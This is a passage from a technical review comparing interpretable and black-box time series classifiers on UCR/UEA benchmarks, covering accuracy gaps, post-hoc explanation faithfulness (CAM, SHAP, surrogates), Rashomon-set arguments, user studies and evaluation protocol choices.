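The leads on EthanolConcentration and PEMS-SF are 7.7 and 3.8 standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain either. The leads on HandMovementDirection and LSST are well under one standard error. On HandMovementDirection, ProtoTSNet leads by about one test series, and the accuracy of its four versions in the ablation study ranges from 42.2% to 53.8%.

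On AtrialFibrillation, ProtoTSNet leads ROCKET by 26.6 points but ties with MTEX-CNN for first place. The dataset contains five-second heart recordings, and the task is to predict whether an episode of irregular rhythm will last for at least another hour, stop by itself after at least a minute, or stop within a second. The test set has 15 series, so ProtoTSNet's 33.3% is five correct answers and ROCKET's 6.7% is one. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better than the formula above, gives a p-value of about 0.17 for the difference. The three classes are equally common, so ProtoTSNet's accuracy is no better than guessing.

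Repeated splits are a better check than any formula. In *The great multivariate time series classification bake off*, Pasos Ruiz, Flynn and colleagues (2020) reshuffled the training and test series of 26 UEA datasets 30 times and averaged the results. ROCKET averaged 24.9% on AtrialFibrillation, so the 6.7% came from an unusually bad split for it. Only MUSE did well, averaging 74.0%. It applies logistic regression to counts of SFA words. This final step is linear, but the words are built from frequencies, so, as in MrSEQL, they are hard to picture as shapes.

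### Whisky bottles

Each series in EthanolConcentration is the spectrum of light passing through a whisky bottle, measured across 1,751 wavelengths rather than over time. The task is to classify the liquid as 35%, 38%, 40% or 45% alcohol. The three channels are repeat readings of the same bottle. According to Bagnall and colleagues, the data cover 44 real bottles, 16 of which have an irregular shape, green glass or no easy path for the light. These differences also change the spectrum.

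Pasos Ruiz and colleagues explain why most classifiers fail. The alcohol affects only a small region of the spectrum, and its effect is much weaker than the variation elsewhere, which is unrelated to the class. A method that compares whole spectra therefore mostly picks up differences between bottles.

A shapelet avoids this. Suppose, for example, that a spectrum has six values and only the last three depend on the alcohol.

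| Reading | Values | Distance to the new reading | Distance to the shapelet (1, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known 40%, green bottle | 5, 8, 5, 1, 2, 1 | 6.56 | 0 |
| Known 45%, clear bottle | 2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New, 40%, clear bottle | 2, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1 | | 0 |

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels the new reading 45% because it came from the same kind of bottle as the 45% reading. The shapelet does not use the first three values and gives the right answer.

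The pattern held across repeated splits. A shapelet transform classifier averaged 82.4%, ROCKET averaged 44.7%, and the three deep networks did little better than guessing. Pasos Ruiz and colleagues also used CAM to see which wavelengths InceptionTime relied on. It had linked noisy parts of the spectrum to the labels and had not reliably found the informative region. All five networks in the ensemble gave similar maps.

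The accuracies above come from splits that may put readings of the same bottle in both the training and test sets. A harder test would use only bottles the classifier has never seen. Bagnall and colleagues supply splits for this, each holding back every reading of one bottle.

### Commuter traffic

PEMS-SF contains readings of how busy San Francisco Bay Area freeway lanes were, taken every ten minutes by 963 sensors. Each series covers one day, and the task is to identify the day of the week. The shapelet classifier probably does better on this task because it selects a few sensors and a few times of day.

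The evidence for this comes from a different model, CIF, a forest of 500 trees that uses summary statistics over intervals. It averaged 99.9% accuracy on the repeated splits. Pasos Ruiz and colleagues counted how often its trees used each sensor. Nine sensors appeared in hundreds of tree splits each, while 747 appeared in fewer than ten. The trees mostly used data from the rush hours and the periods around them.

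A classifier could use the right time of day and still predict the wrong weekday. For one Tuesday in the test set, CIF gave Tuesday a probability of 0.76 and the shapelet classifier gave it 0.31, its highest for any class. InceptionTime gave Tuesday 0.04 and Thursday 0.72, although its CAM scores highlighted the rush hours, so it had apparently used a sensible part of the data. A user who saw only the highlighted region might well have trusted the wrong answer.

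### Bird calls, light curves and hand movements

DuckDuckGeese contains five-second recordings of two kinds of whistling duck and three kinds of goose, with 20 recordings of each. Each channel is one frequency band. ProtoTSNet's prototypes each cover about a tenth of a second of sound, which could suit calls that differ in tone more than in rhythm. The model keeps the best match anywhere in the recording, so the bird can call at any moment.

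Prototypes may not explain ProtoTSNet's accuracy. InceptionTime, which has none, averaged 63.5% on the repeated splits, compared with 46.1% for ROCKET. Pasos Ruiz and colleagues suggest that InceptionTime does well because its first layer compresses the many sparse frequency bands into a few useful combinations. ProtoTSNet can also learn which bands to use. The channel masks that support its importance scores contribute little to accuracy, since an ordinary encoder with the same pretraining scores 68.0%.

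The LSST task is to classify simulated astronomical objects into 14 types from their changing brightness in six colour bands. A shapelet could detect a sudden brightening anywhere in the record, but the results give no reason to prefer shapelets. MUSE had the highest average accuracy on the repeated splits, at 63.6%, and ROCKET had 63.2%.

HandMovementDirection contains magnetic recordings of brain activity from two people moving a joystick in one of four directions. Each recording starts 0.4 seconds before the movement and ends 0.6 seconds after it, so a relevant signal should appear at a similar time in every series. This timing favours fixed intervals over patterns that can occur anywhere, and CIF had the best average accuracy on the repeated splits, at 52.2%. ProtoTSNet's narrow win is not evidence for local patterns, because its prototypes for this dataset are as long as the whole series.

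### Does the constraint match how the classes differ?

A shapelet classifier assumes that a short stretch of one channel can separate the classes. This seems to be largely true of EthanolConcentration and PEMS-SF, and it is the best explanation for the two clear wins there. The same assumption lowers accuracy on other datasets. On Handwriting, where the order of strokes may matter, the shapelet classifier trails ROCKET by 19 points.

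Interpretability alone does not make a classifier accurate. ProtoTSNet scores 29.4% on EthanolConcentration, close to guessing, and 84.9% on PEMS-SF, more than 10 points behind the shapelet classifier. It also compares short stretches of a series, but only after transforming the series with an encoder, which can pick up differences between bottles.

A model does not have to be interpretable to get most of the benefit of shapelet patterns. HIVE-COTE is a black box that contains a shapelet classifier, and it averaged 80.7% accuracy on EthanolConcentration and 98.0% on PEMS-SF.

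The winning shapelet model is hard to read. Its final stage is a rotation forest, whose trees split on weighted combinations of features instead of one feature at a time. A single split might test whether 0.4 times the distance to one shapelet minus 0.7 times the distance to another is below 2.1, and the prediction combines many trees of such splits. The two clearest wins show that a model that uses readable patterns as inputs can be very accurate, but not that a decision rule a person could follow would be equally accurate.

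### Does the constraint reduce overfitting?

Interpretable models do not win mainly on datasets with little training data, even though a restricted model has fewer ways to fit chance patterns and so should do best there. Among the datasets where they win, DuckDuckGeese has ten training series per class, but PEMS-SF has about 38, HandMovementDirection 40, EthanolConcentration about 65 and LSST about 176. Across the archive, ProtoTSNet's mean gap to ROCKET is about the same on datasets with little training data as on the rest.

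Reduced overfitting can explain an interpretable model's win only if the model is more restricted than its competitors. MILLET's attention network makes it less restricted than plain InceptionTime, so its weaker results on small training sets don't contradict this explanation.

On EthanolConcentration, overfitting and a well-matched constraint may be the same explanation. InceptionTime overfitted by linking noise to the labels, and a shapelet uses less of the spectrum, which leaves fewer such links to find. Training accuracy would help to separate the two explanations. A black box that fits its training spectra almost perfectly but fails on new ones has overfitted, whereas one that also fails on the training spectra either cannot represent the relevant pattern or has trained badly.

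### Does the interpretable part add something useful?

MILLET's conjunctive pooling lets a network give some time points more weight than others. Early and colleagues also expect running the attention and classification steps in parallel to help, because the classifier then cannot depend on attention to alter its inputs first. These design choices can explain small gains such as MILLET's, which are at most one point on average, but not the 31-point lead of a shapelet classifier that has no attention network.

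The gain also does not depend on showing anyone an explanation. A developer could add attention to a black box to improve its accuracy and never display the attention weights. The extra flexibility improves the prediction, and the explanation is a by-product.

### Was the black box a poor choice?

Comparing the ante-hoc models with the strongest competitor on each dataset, instead of with ROCKET, removes their two largest reliable leads. The last column averages over 30 splits, so differences of a few points from the ante-hoc scores mean little.

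| Dataset | Best ante-hoc model (%) | ROCKET, same experiment (%) | Strong competitor, 30 splits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EthanolConcentration | 75.7 | 44.5 | 80.7 (HIVE-COTE) |
| PEMS-SF | 95.6 | 83.2 | 99.9 (CIF) |
| DuckDuckGeese | 68.8 | 52.0 | 63.5 (InceptionTime) |
| HandMovementDirection | 53.0 | 51.4 | 52.2 (CIF) |
| LSST | 64.1 | 63.7 | 63.2 (ROCKET) |

This comparison is a little unfair to the ante-hoc models because the competitor was chosen after the results were known, and in practice nobody knows in advance which black box will suit a new dataset. Even so, it shows that much of the apparent benefit of interpretability comes from ROCKET's weaknesses. Pasos Ruiz and colleagues found that when ROCKET fails, it tends to fail badly. It beat HIVE-COTE on 17 of 26 datasets, yet its mean accuracy was 0.7 points lower.

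Tuning also matters, and ProtoTSNet received more of it than ROCKET did. Some of the networks may also not have trained properly. On LSST, for example, ProtoTSNet beats LITEMVTime by 28.9 points, but LITEMVTime appears to have learned almost nothing on that dataset. It scores 31.3%, while always choosing the most common class would score 31.5%.

### When many models are equally good

A more general argument holds that accurate simple models should often exist, whatever the particular dataset. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, base it on what they call the Rashomon set, after the film in which several characters give different accounts of the same crime. The set contains every model whose training error is within a small margin θ of the best:

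Rashomon set = { models f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + θ }

The Rashomon set contains every model that performs within a margin θ of the best one. With θ = 0.01, that margin is one percentage point. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the models under consideration that belong to this set. If the ratio is large, many models perform well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

Suppose that a share R of all models is good and that the n simple models are spread among the rest like a random sample. The chance that at least one simple model is good is then about

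1 − (1 − R)ⁿ

If 1% of models are good, a random sample of 459 simple models has a 99% chance of including at least one good one. If only 0.1% are good, it takes about 4,600. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models are never a random sample. Their more realistic version of the argument requires a smooth measure of error and, for every complex model, a simple model close to it.

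The resulting guarantee concerns training error. If some simple model has a true error within γ of the best complex model's, then with probability at least 1 − ε,

lowest training error of a simple model ≤ best complex model's true error + γ + sqrt( log(1/ε) / (2n) )

where n is now the number of training examples. With the 267 training series of PEMS-SF and ε = 0.05, the last term alone is 7.5 points. Nobody can check the main condition either, because it depends on errors over all possible data.

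Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why the Rashomon ratio is often large, starting from random errors in the labels. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases and 20% of the labels flip at random, its measured error becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. The variance of its error on a single case rises from 0.09 to 0.19, so training results predict test results less reliably. An analyst who notices this in cross-validation switches to a simpler type of model, such as a shallower tree. Simpler types tend to have a higher Rashomon ratio, because adding complexity creates bad models faster than good ones. An even simpler model may then do just as well.

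The proofs for noisy labels assume two classes, an error measure that counts only right and wrong answers, and labels that flip independently. The argument also depends on the analyst responding to overfitting by choosing simpler models. Semenova and colleagues tested it on tabular data with decision trees and linear models, not on time series. Raw series may well violate the requirement that every complex model has a simple one close to it. For example, a shallow tree that splits on the 212th value cannot imitate a filter that finds a pattern wherever it occurs. Simple models that use shapelets or interval statistics might come closer, since these features allow for some variation in the pattern's position.

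Where the argument does apply, it mainly implies that a simple model can roughly tie with the best one. A win could come only from the step in which the analyst simplifies and gains test accuracy, which is the overfitting explanation again.

Semenova and colleagues suggest that the Rashomon set is likely to be large when many different algorithms perform about equally well without overfitting. Epilepsy, a dataset of wrist movements, fits this description. All eight classifiers in the experiment by Małkus and colleagues score between 89.7% and 99.6%, and the shapelet classifier is half a percentage point behind ROCKET. Similar scores can also mean that there is nothing to learn. On SelfRegulationSCP2, which has two equally common classes, all eight score between 49% and 57%, and Bagnall and colleagues doubt that the brain signals contain any useful information about the class.

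The two clear wins do not fit this pattern. Accuracies range from 26.3% to 75.7% on EthanolConcentration and from 49.5% to 95.6% on PEMS-SF, so good models are hard to find on both. The labels should also be nearly free of error, because the researchers mixed the alcohol solutions themselves and the PEMS-SF labels are days of the week, which are known. The noise is in the inputs, from differences in bottles and traffic, and the shapelet classifier wins because it can ignore most of it.

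## What post-hoc explained models offer in return for their accuracy

A developer can also train the most accurate black box available and explain its predictions afterwards. Explaining the predictions doesn't change them, so the model loses no accuracy. But the explanation may be wrong, because a separate method has to reconstruct what the black box did. Małkus and colleagues warn that such reconstructions can be inaccurate or misleading.

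The comparison with interpretable-by-design models therefore depends on faithfulness. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot et al., 2026) defines faithfulness as how well an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, so that someone could predict the model's output from the explanation. A heat map that highlights an abnormal heartbeat is unfaithful if the model relied on background noise, even if a doctor finds the heat map convincing.

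### Class activation maps

For each time point, CAM takes the features the network computes before averaging over time, multiplies them by the last layer's weights for one class, and adds up the results.

Suppose the network has two features, with weights of 2 and −1 for "abnormal". At three time points the features are (0, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 1), so the CAM scores are −1, 6 and −1. Their average is 1.33, the same value the network computes from its averaged features, (1, 0.67), before it adds a constant.

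The CAM map therefore accounts for the last step of the prediction as exactly as MILLET's time-point scores do. For this type of network, the label "post-hoc" is a poor guide to CAM's faithfulness.

### SHAP

SHAP needs only the model's outputs. It blanks out parts of the series in different combinations and calculates each part's average effect on the output, called its Shapley value.

Suppose a model gives a heart recording a 90% probability of being abnormal. The probability is 30% with only the first half of the recording, 60% with only the second half, and 20% with neither. Adding the first half raises the probability by 10 points when the second half is missing and by 30 when it is present, so the first half is credited with the average, 20 points. The second half is credited with 50 points, the average of 40 and 60. The two credits add up to the full 70-point rise from 20% to 90%.

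A series of 1,008 time points has 2¹⁰⁰⁸ combinations of included and omitted points, so in practice SHAP tests a small sample of them. It also has to replace the values it leaves out. Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023) point out in *XTSC-Bench* that the usual substitutes, such as zeros, may carry information in a time series. In WebTraffic, for example, a stretch of near-zero traffic marks the class "Cutoff".

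According to Mekonnen in *Explaining Time Series Classifiers Through Post-Hoc XAI Methods Capturing Temporal Dependencies*, grouping time points into segments reduces the number of combinations, but the explanation can then change with their width. Treating every time point separately avoids having to choose a segment width but ignores how neighbouring values depend on each other.

### When the explanation restricts the model

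CAM needs a model with an averaging layer, but this requirement lowers accuracy only slightly, since InceptionTime has such a layer and comes close to the best black boxes on the UCR archive. HC2 and ROCKET do not have one, so explaining them requires SHAP or another method that runs the model many times, which takes very long with an ensemble as slow as HC2.

Grad-CAM works on a wider range of convolutional networks, but the special architectures that XCM and MTEX-CNN use with it probably contributed to their low accuracy in the ProtoTSNet experiment. A post-hoc explanation avoids a loss of accuracy only if the developer would have chosen the same model without needing an explanation.

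### A test with known evidence

Early and colleagues compared CAM, SHAP and MILLET on WebTraffic, where the position of the evidence is known. They used NDCG@n, which checks how many of the n class-bearing time points an explanation puts in its first n places, with more credit for higher places:

NDCG@n = Σ rel(j) / log₂(j + 1) ÷ Σ 1 / log₂(j + 1)

Both sums run over places j = 1 to n, and rel(j) is 1 if the time point in place j carries the class and 0 otherwise. If two time points carry the class and the explanation ranks them first and third, the score is 1 / (1 + 0.63) = 0.61. If it ranks them second and third, the score is 0.39.

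On average, a random order scores n divided by the length of the series, which is about 0.14 for WebTraffic's nine classes with a disturbance.

| Explanation | FCN | ResNet | InceptionTime | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.532 | 0.582 | 0.707 | 0.607 |
| SHAP, best result per backbone | 0.283 | 0.257 | 0.259 | 0.266 |
| MILLET, instance pooling | 0.540 | 0.584 | 0.704 | 0.609 |
| MILLET, additive pooling | 0.532 | 0.589 | 0.684 | 0.602 |
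| MILLET, best result per backbone | 0.540 | 0.591 | 0.704 | 0.612 |

The built-in explanation is barely better than CAM. Its lead of 0.005 depends on choosing the best pooling method for each backbone after seeing the results. With instance pooling throughout, the lead is 0.002, and with additive pooling, CAM is ahead. Instance pooling ranks time points by essentially the same formula as CAM, so the difference between those two must come from padding, dropout, positional encoding or chance.

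On InceptionTime, the most accurate backbone, CAM has an NDCG@n of 0.707 and conjunctive pooling 0.694. Early and colleagues think MILLET scores lower there because it highlights fewer time points. In "Cutoff" series, it mainly marks the start and end of the drop in traffic. The network may use only those parts, in which case the explanation is faithful but still scores lower, because NDCG@n measures agreement with where the evidence lies in the data, whether or not the model uses all of it.

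SHAP does much worse, but this was a hard test for it. Early and colleagues sampled 500 combinations to estimate 1,008 values, which is too few to isolate the effect of each time point. They left out versions of SHAP that group time points because those give coarser explanations. The result is good evidence against using point-by-point SHAP on long series, especially since SHAP took over 800 times as long as MILLET on the Fish dataset, but it is little evidence about SHAP on segments.

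### Why AOPCR scores are hard to compare

Most real datasets do not record which time points determine the class, so researchers often use AOPCR instead. Early and colleagues remove time points in order of importance, 5% of the series at a time, until half of it is gone. After each removal, they record how far the model's score for the class has fallen. AOPCR is the average fall minus the average fall when they remove time points in random order.

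Suppose the score starts at 6 and drops to 4 and then 3 when the most important blocks are removed first, but to 5.5 and then 5 when blocks are removed in random order. The average falls are 2.5 and 0.75, so AOPCR is 1.75. Multiplying all the model's scores by five raises AOPCR to 8.75 without changing the predicted classes or the order of importance.

Rehman and Mondal found this effect in practice. They trained MILLET on WebTraffic with their own procedure and with the original one, which is nearly four times as long. The longer training multiplied AOPCR by 4.9 but lowered NDCG@n from 0.681 to 0.643. They explain that longer training makes a model more confident, so each removal lowers its score further whether or not the explanation has improved.

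| Model on WebTraffic | Training | AOPCR | NDCG@n |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, conjunctive pooling | Shorter | 3.83 | 0.533 |
| ResNet, conjunctive pooling | Shorter | 2.95 | 0.554 |
| InceptionTime, conjunctive pooling | Shorter | 2.46 | 0.681 |
| SEA-Net, small, Top-k pooling | Shorter | 2.50 | 0.765 |
| InceptionTime, conjunctive pooling | Longer | 12.06 | 0.643 |

The fall in NDCG@n is less certain than the rise in AOPCR, because the 0.643 is an average of only two runs, and the five original MILLET runs, which also used the longer training, average 0.674. The safer conclusion is that the explanations did not improve.

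Rehman and Mondal recommend comparing AOPCR only between models with the same training budget. Their results suggest that even these comparisons may be unreliable, since among the four models with the shorter training, FCN has the highest AOPCR but the lowest NDCG@n.

This weakens two of Early and colleagues' claims. They report that MILLET explains its predictions better than CAM on the 85 UCR datasets, with an AOPCR of 6.00 against 5.71. The networks all had the same training budget, but CAM and MILLET explained different networks, whose scores may be on different scales. The 6.00 figure also uses the best pooling method for each backbone. Conjunctive pooling alone averages 5.76, and on ResNet, CAM scores higher, at 6.45 against 6.01.

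They also describe a trade-off in which more complex backbones predict better but have worse explanations. With CAM, AOPCR on the UCR archive falls from 6.53 for FCN to 4.14 for InceptionTime. On WebTraffic, though, InceptionTime is the most accurate network and its map also locates the evidence best, with an NDCG@n of 0.707 compared with 0.532 for FCN.

MILLET's lead over SHAP still holds, because Early and colleagues applied both to the same networks. With instance pooling on InceptionTime, MILLET's AOPCR is 13.2 and SHAP's is −4.0, which is worse than a random order. But SHAP's NDCG@n of 0.259 is better than random, so whether an explanation appears useful can depend on the measure.

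### Newer post-hoc methods

Höllig and colleagues tested 11 post-hoc methods on 120 artificial datasets, half of them multivariate, with series of 50 steps. They explained only classifiers with more than 90% accuracy, so that a poor explanation would not simply reflect a poor model. No method was best overall, and methods designed for time series did not consistently beat simple ones based on gradients or on blanking out values. All the methods were worse at locating the known evidence in multivariate data than in univariate data.

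Methods that explain whole segments have since done much better. *ShapeX* (2025) learns shapelets, uses them to cut the series into segments, and computes a Shapley value for each segment. *CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach so that the importance of a pattern can depend on the rest of the series. For example, a spike in heart rate may mean something different during exercise than at rest.

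Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with MILLET on four artificial datasets and one of real heart recordings. Their main measure, AUPRC, is highest when an explanation highlights all the class-bearing time points and nothing else. The first column of figures averages their results for the artificial datasets:

| Explanation | Type | Artificial data | Heart recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILLET | Built-in | 0.21 | 0.30 |
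| Integrated gradients | Post-hoc | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| ShapeX | Post-hoc | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| CoLaX | Post-hoc | 0.89 | 0.74 |

Integrated gradients adds up the model's gradients between a neutral input and the real one. Even this older method beats MILLET here, which is the strongest evidence so far against assuming that built-in explanations are better.

The comparison is uneven, however. The post-hoc methods explain a Transformer, while MILLET can explain only its own predictions, so its low score may partly reflect poor classification of these series. The artificial datasets come from the ShapeX study and contain the kind of patterns that shapelet methods look for. MILLET also tends to mark only part of a pattern, which would lower its score.

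AUPRC has the same limitation as NDCG@n. CoLaX learns which segments to select partly from the true class labels, then uses the Transformer to measure how much each one matters. This should help it find the evidence in the data, but the Transformer may have used something else.

### Surrogate models

Another post-hoc approach trains a simple model to imitate the black box and uses this surrogate as the explanation. LIME does this for one prediction at a time, by fitting a linear model to the black box's outputs on altered copies of the series. LEFTIST, a version of LIME for time series, was the least faithful method in the tests by Höllig and colleagues, who attribute this to its reliance on a surrogate.

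Later work tries to give the surrogate better inputs. *InteDisUX* (2025) uses information from the black box to choose the segments. It was more faithful than LIME-based methods on 12 datasets and more robust on eight of them. *LOMATCE* (2025) describes the altered copies by their rises, falls, peaks and troughs before fitting a linear model. On some UCR datasets, it located the important time points better than competing methods.

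Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *TSProto*, explain the whole black box instead of one prediction. Both also worked on ProtoTSNet, which builds its prototypes into the network. TSProto works afterwards, in three steps:

1. SHAP or a similar method marks the parts of each series that matter to the black box.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar parts into prototypes.
3. A decision tree learns to classify the series from features such as whether a prototype is present.

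The tree can be very small. An example in Ecosyste.ms' *TSProto* (2024), a directory entry for the software, has a maximum depth of two, so a prediction takes at most two questions. Across 61 datasets, Bobek and Nalepa report an F1 score for fidelity, or agreement with the black box, about 10% higher on average than those of other prototype methods and readable models. This does not mean that the tree classifies 10% better.

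A surrogate tree that is less accurate than the black box will explain some of its predictions wrongly. If the black box labels 95% of series correctly and the tree 85%, the two must disagree on at least 10% of series. For those, the user keeps the black box's prediction, but the tree gives reasons for a different label. Even when the labels agree, the two models may have reached them for different reasons. TSProto also depends on SHAP or a similar method to find the important parts of a series, so errors at that stage can carry over into the tree.

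### Do people understand the explanations?

Very few user studies directly compare built-in with post-hoc explanations of time series. Most of the evidence from users is about different kinds of post-hoc explanation.

In *XAI for Time Series Classification*, Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues (2024) asked 65 students and researchers to predict how a network would label new series. One group saw three typical series from each class. A second group also saw counterfactuals, which are altered versions of those series that the network puts in the other class. A third could also edit the series and watch the label change. Every task had two classes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

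| What people saw | Italian power demand (%) | Chinatown pedestrians (%) | Car charging (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical series | 65.9 | 79.4 | 65.3 | 70.2 |
| + counterfactuals | 61.9 | 81.3 | 54.4 | 65.9 |
| + editing | 60.2 | 76.2 | 55.7 | 64.0 |

More explanation did not help, and may have made people perform slightly worse. Each group had only about 16 to 24 people per dataset, so the differences between groups are uncertain. Håvardstun and colleagues suggest that people who could edit the series may have found exceptions to a useful rule of thumb and abandoned it.

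The scores are also weaker evidence that people understood the network than they seem. A clustering algorithm chose the typical series because they were representative, but the network may not have relied on the features that made them representative. On the Chinatown data, the network was 96% accurate, so anyone who learned to tell weekends from weekdays would predict its labels well without knowing how it worked.

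Written rules may be easier to use than pictures. Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn typical series into short rules and tested the rules with 20 people. The rules helped when the classes differed in a clear, localised way, but not much when the difference was a broader trend. Bobek and Nalepa report positive feedback on TSProto from 17 experts, but people can like an explanation without being able to use it to predict what the model will do.

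Researchers usually assume that a more faithful explanation helps people understand the model better. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier work had not tested this by deliberately varying how correct the explanations were. A higher NDCG@n or AOPCR is therefore not enough to show that a doctor would be better at spotting the model's mistakes.

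## How the comparator and the test protocol change the measured cost

ProtoTSNet's average accuracy is 5.7 points lower than ROCKET's and 2.5 points higher than TapNet's. Neither competitor provides explanations for its predictions, so most of the eight-point difference in the apparent accuracy loss from interpretability comes from the choice of black box. Both competitors are about six years old.

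### Stronger black boxes

On univariate data, several classifiers now beat ROCKET. *CADENCE* (2026), which introduces a network of its own, lists these mean accuracies over 109 UCR datasets, each with 30 different training and test splits:

| Classifier | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| HC2 | 89.0 |
| MultiROCKET+Hydra | 88.2 |
| MultiROCKET, default size | 88.0 |
| HIVE-COTE 1 | 87.9 |
| Hydra | 87.1 |

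ROCKET comes somewhere below Hydra, so replacing it with HC2 would widen an interpretable model's gap by at least 1.8 points.

The choice of comparator seems to matter less on multivariate data. *Improving Multivariate Time Series Classification with Class-Wise Training and Model Aggregation* (2026) compared ROCKET with four of its descendants on 25 UEA datasets and found no significant differences. MiniROCKET and MultiROCKET+Hydra each beat the other on 12 datasets and tied on one. ROCKET is therefore a reasonable comparator for ProtoTSNet, although a difference of a point or two could easily go undetected with 25 datasets.

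On the original splits of 85 UCR datasets, HC2 averages 86.0% accuracy, the interval forest r-STSF 84.2%, and RDST 85.0%, according to results that Early and colleagues took from *Bake off redux*. RDST compares a series with randomly sampled shapelets whose points may lie several steps apart. The individual features of r-STSF and RDST are readable, but both classifiers combine too many of them for anyone to follow a prediction, so their small gaps to HC2 are little evidence of how much accuracy is lost by making decisions readable.

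### Pretrained models

The newest comparators are pretrained on data from outside the task. *MantisV2* (Feofanov, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer on two million artificial series. The transformer learned to produce similar features for two randomly cropped copies of the same series, and different features for copies of different series. For a new task, the transformer stays fixed, and a random forest or logistic regression learns to classify from its features.

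Catch22+ is the closest to an interpretable competitor in the experiments. It adds statistics for separate sections of the series to the Catch22 set and also uses a random forest. Its average accuracy is 75.6% on 19 UCR datasets of human activity, compared with 80.1% for MantisV2, and 81.4% on nine UEA datasets of human activity, compared with 87.4%. But across all 128 UCR datasets, Catch22+ beats two other pretrained models, NuTime and MOMENT, even though MOMENT was trained on more than a billion examples.

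Three UEA datasets of brain signals allow a rough comparison with the ProtoTSNet experiment:

| Dataset | ProtoTSNet (%) | Shapelets (%) | ROCKET (%) | MantisV2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FingerMovements | 53.8 | 55.8 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| SelfRegulationSCP1 | 76.0 | 83.7 | 84.3 | 81.3 |
| SelfRegulationSCP2 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 57.2 | 51.7 |

MantisV2 scores between the two ante-hoc models each time. On two of the datasets, nearly every model performs close to chance, so I would conclude only that pretraining does not guarantee a lead.

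A pretrained comparator can also have an unfair advantage. The first version of Mantis was pretrained on a collection that included training series from both archives. Feofanov and colleagues removed this overlap by using artificial data, and accuracy hardly changed. With the original architecture and a random forest, accuracy was 79.2% after pretraining on 1.89 million series, some of them from the UCR archive, and 78.8% after pretraining on 100,000 artificial series. However, they chose MantisV2's architecture using accuracy on the UCR archive, which probably inflates its accuracy there slightly.

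*TimEE* (2026) introduces a model that takes the labelled training series as input and classifies new series without further training. It beats earlier pretrained models, including MantisV2, on the 128 UCR datasets. Its baselines include Catch22 but no prototype network, shapelet network or version of MILLET. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) does include RDST, along with HC2 and pretrained models. None of these experiments compares ProtoTSNet, MILLET or INSHAPE with the newest pretrained models, so the accuracy gap between them is unknown.

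### What to do with failed runs

Małkus and colleagues ranked a method last on any dataset where it did not finish, reasoning that these runs needed impractical computing resources. This penalises ROCKET on four datasets, the shapelet classifier and PETSC on five each, and LITEMVTime on one.

ROCKET probably failed on the four datasets because the software accepted only series of equal length. These four are the only datasets in the archive whose series vary in length. Computing demands are an unlikely reason, because JapaneseVowels, one of the four, has just 270 training series of at most 29 steps, while ROCKET ran successfully on FaceDetection, which has 5,890 series and 144 channels.

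All eight methods finished on 20 datasets. The last two columns below are calculated from the accuracies on those 20. Tied methods each get the average of their ranks.

| Method | Published rank, 30 datasets | Rank, 20 datasets | Mean accuracy, 20 datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | 2.73 | 2.30 | 74.6 |
| LITEMVTime | 3.03 | 3.50 | 71.0 |
| Shapelets | 4.43 | 3.60 | 74.8 |
| ProtoTSNet | 3.90 | 4.23 | 69.5 |
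| TapNet | 4.33 | 4.63 | 68.4 |
| PETSC | 5.30 | 4.90 | 69.3 |
| MTEX-CNN | 5.73 | 6.18 | 62.5 |
| XCM | 6.00 | 6.68 | 57.2 |

The shapelet classifier overtakes ProtoTSNet and matches ROCKET on mean accuracy. The gap in average rank between ProtoTSNet and ROCKET grows from 1.17 to 1.93. A gap of 1.93 would have been just large enough to be significant with 30 datasets, but with 20 the Nemenyi threshold rises to 2.35.

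Dropping the incomplete datasets creates a different bias. It removes EigenWorms, where ROCKET has its largest lead, and DuckDuckGeese, where ProtoTSNet beats every competitor. It also hides the shapelet classifier's failure on EigenWorms, which matters to anyone with very long series. Reporting results both with and without the incomplete datasets seems best. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) does this by comparing ten methods on the datasets where all of them have valid results and giving the complete results separately.

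Some teams exclude datasets before testing. The classifier in *RocketPFN* (2026) handles at most ten classes, which rules out 25 UCR and seven UEA datasets. The same limit would remove Handwriting from the ProtoTSNet experiment and lower the mean gap to ROCKET from 5.7 points to 4.6.

### Average ranks depend on who else competes

On the 20 complete datasets, ProtoTSNet ranks an average of 0.40 places ahead of TapNet. The order reverses if we leave out XCM and MTEX-CNN, whose published accuracies Małkus and colleagues could not reproduce, and PETSC, which they had to tune differently. Among the remaining five methods, TapNet's average rank is 3.53 and ProtoTSNet's is 3.55.

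ProtoTSNet wins ten of its direct comparisons with TapNet, loses nine and ties one. Its original lead came from how often the three weaker methods ranked between the two.

Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem. The class-wise training study reports wins, draws and losses for every pair of methods in a grid, with a Wilcoxon test for each pair. *RocketPFN* also compares methods in pairs, using every dataset for which both have a result, so a third method's failures cannot affect the comparison.

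### One network, several accuracies

Published accuracies for MILLET with InceptionTime range from 82.7% to 85.6% on the UCR archive. The highest figure is for an ensemble of five networks. Single networks with the same training average about 84.5%, and Rehman and Mondal got 82.7% with much shorter training. The other two backbones show the same pattern:

| Backbone, conjunctive pooling | Ensemble of five (%) | Average of single networks (%) | Single network, shorter training (%) |
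|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 83.8 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| ResNet | 84.5 | 83.4 | 81.3 |
| InceptionTime | 85.6 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

The first column covers 85 datasets and the other two cover 84, which accounts for the small difference from the 84.5% above.

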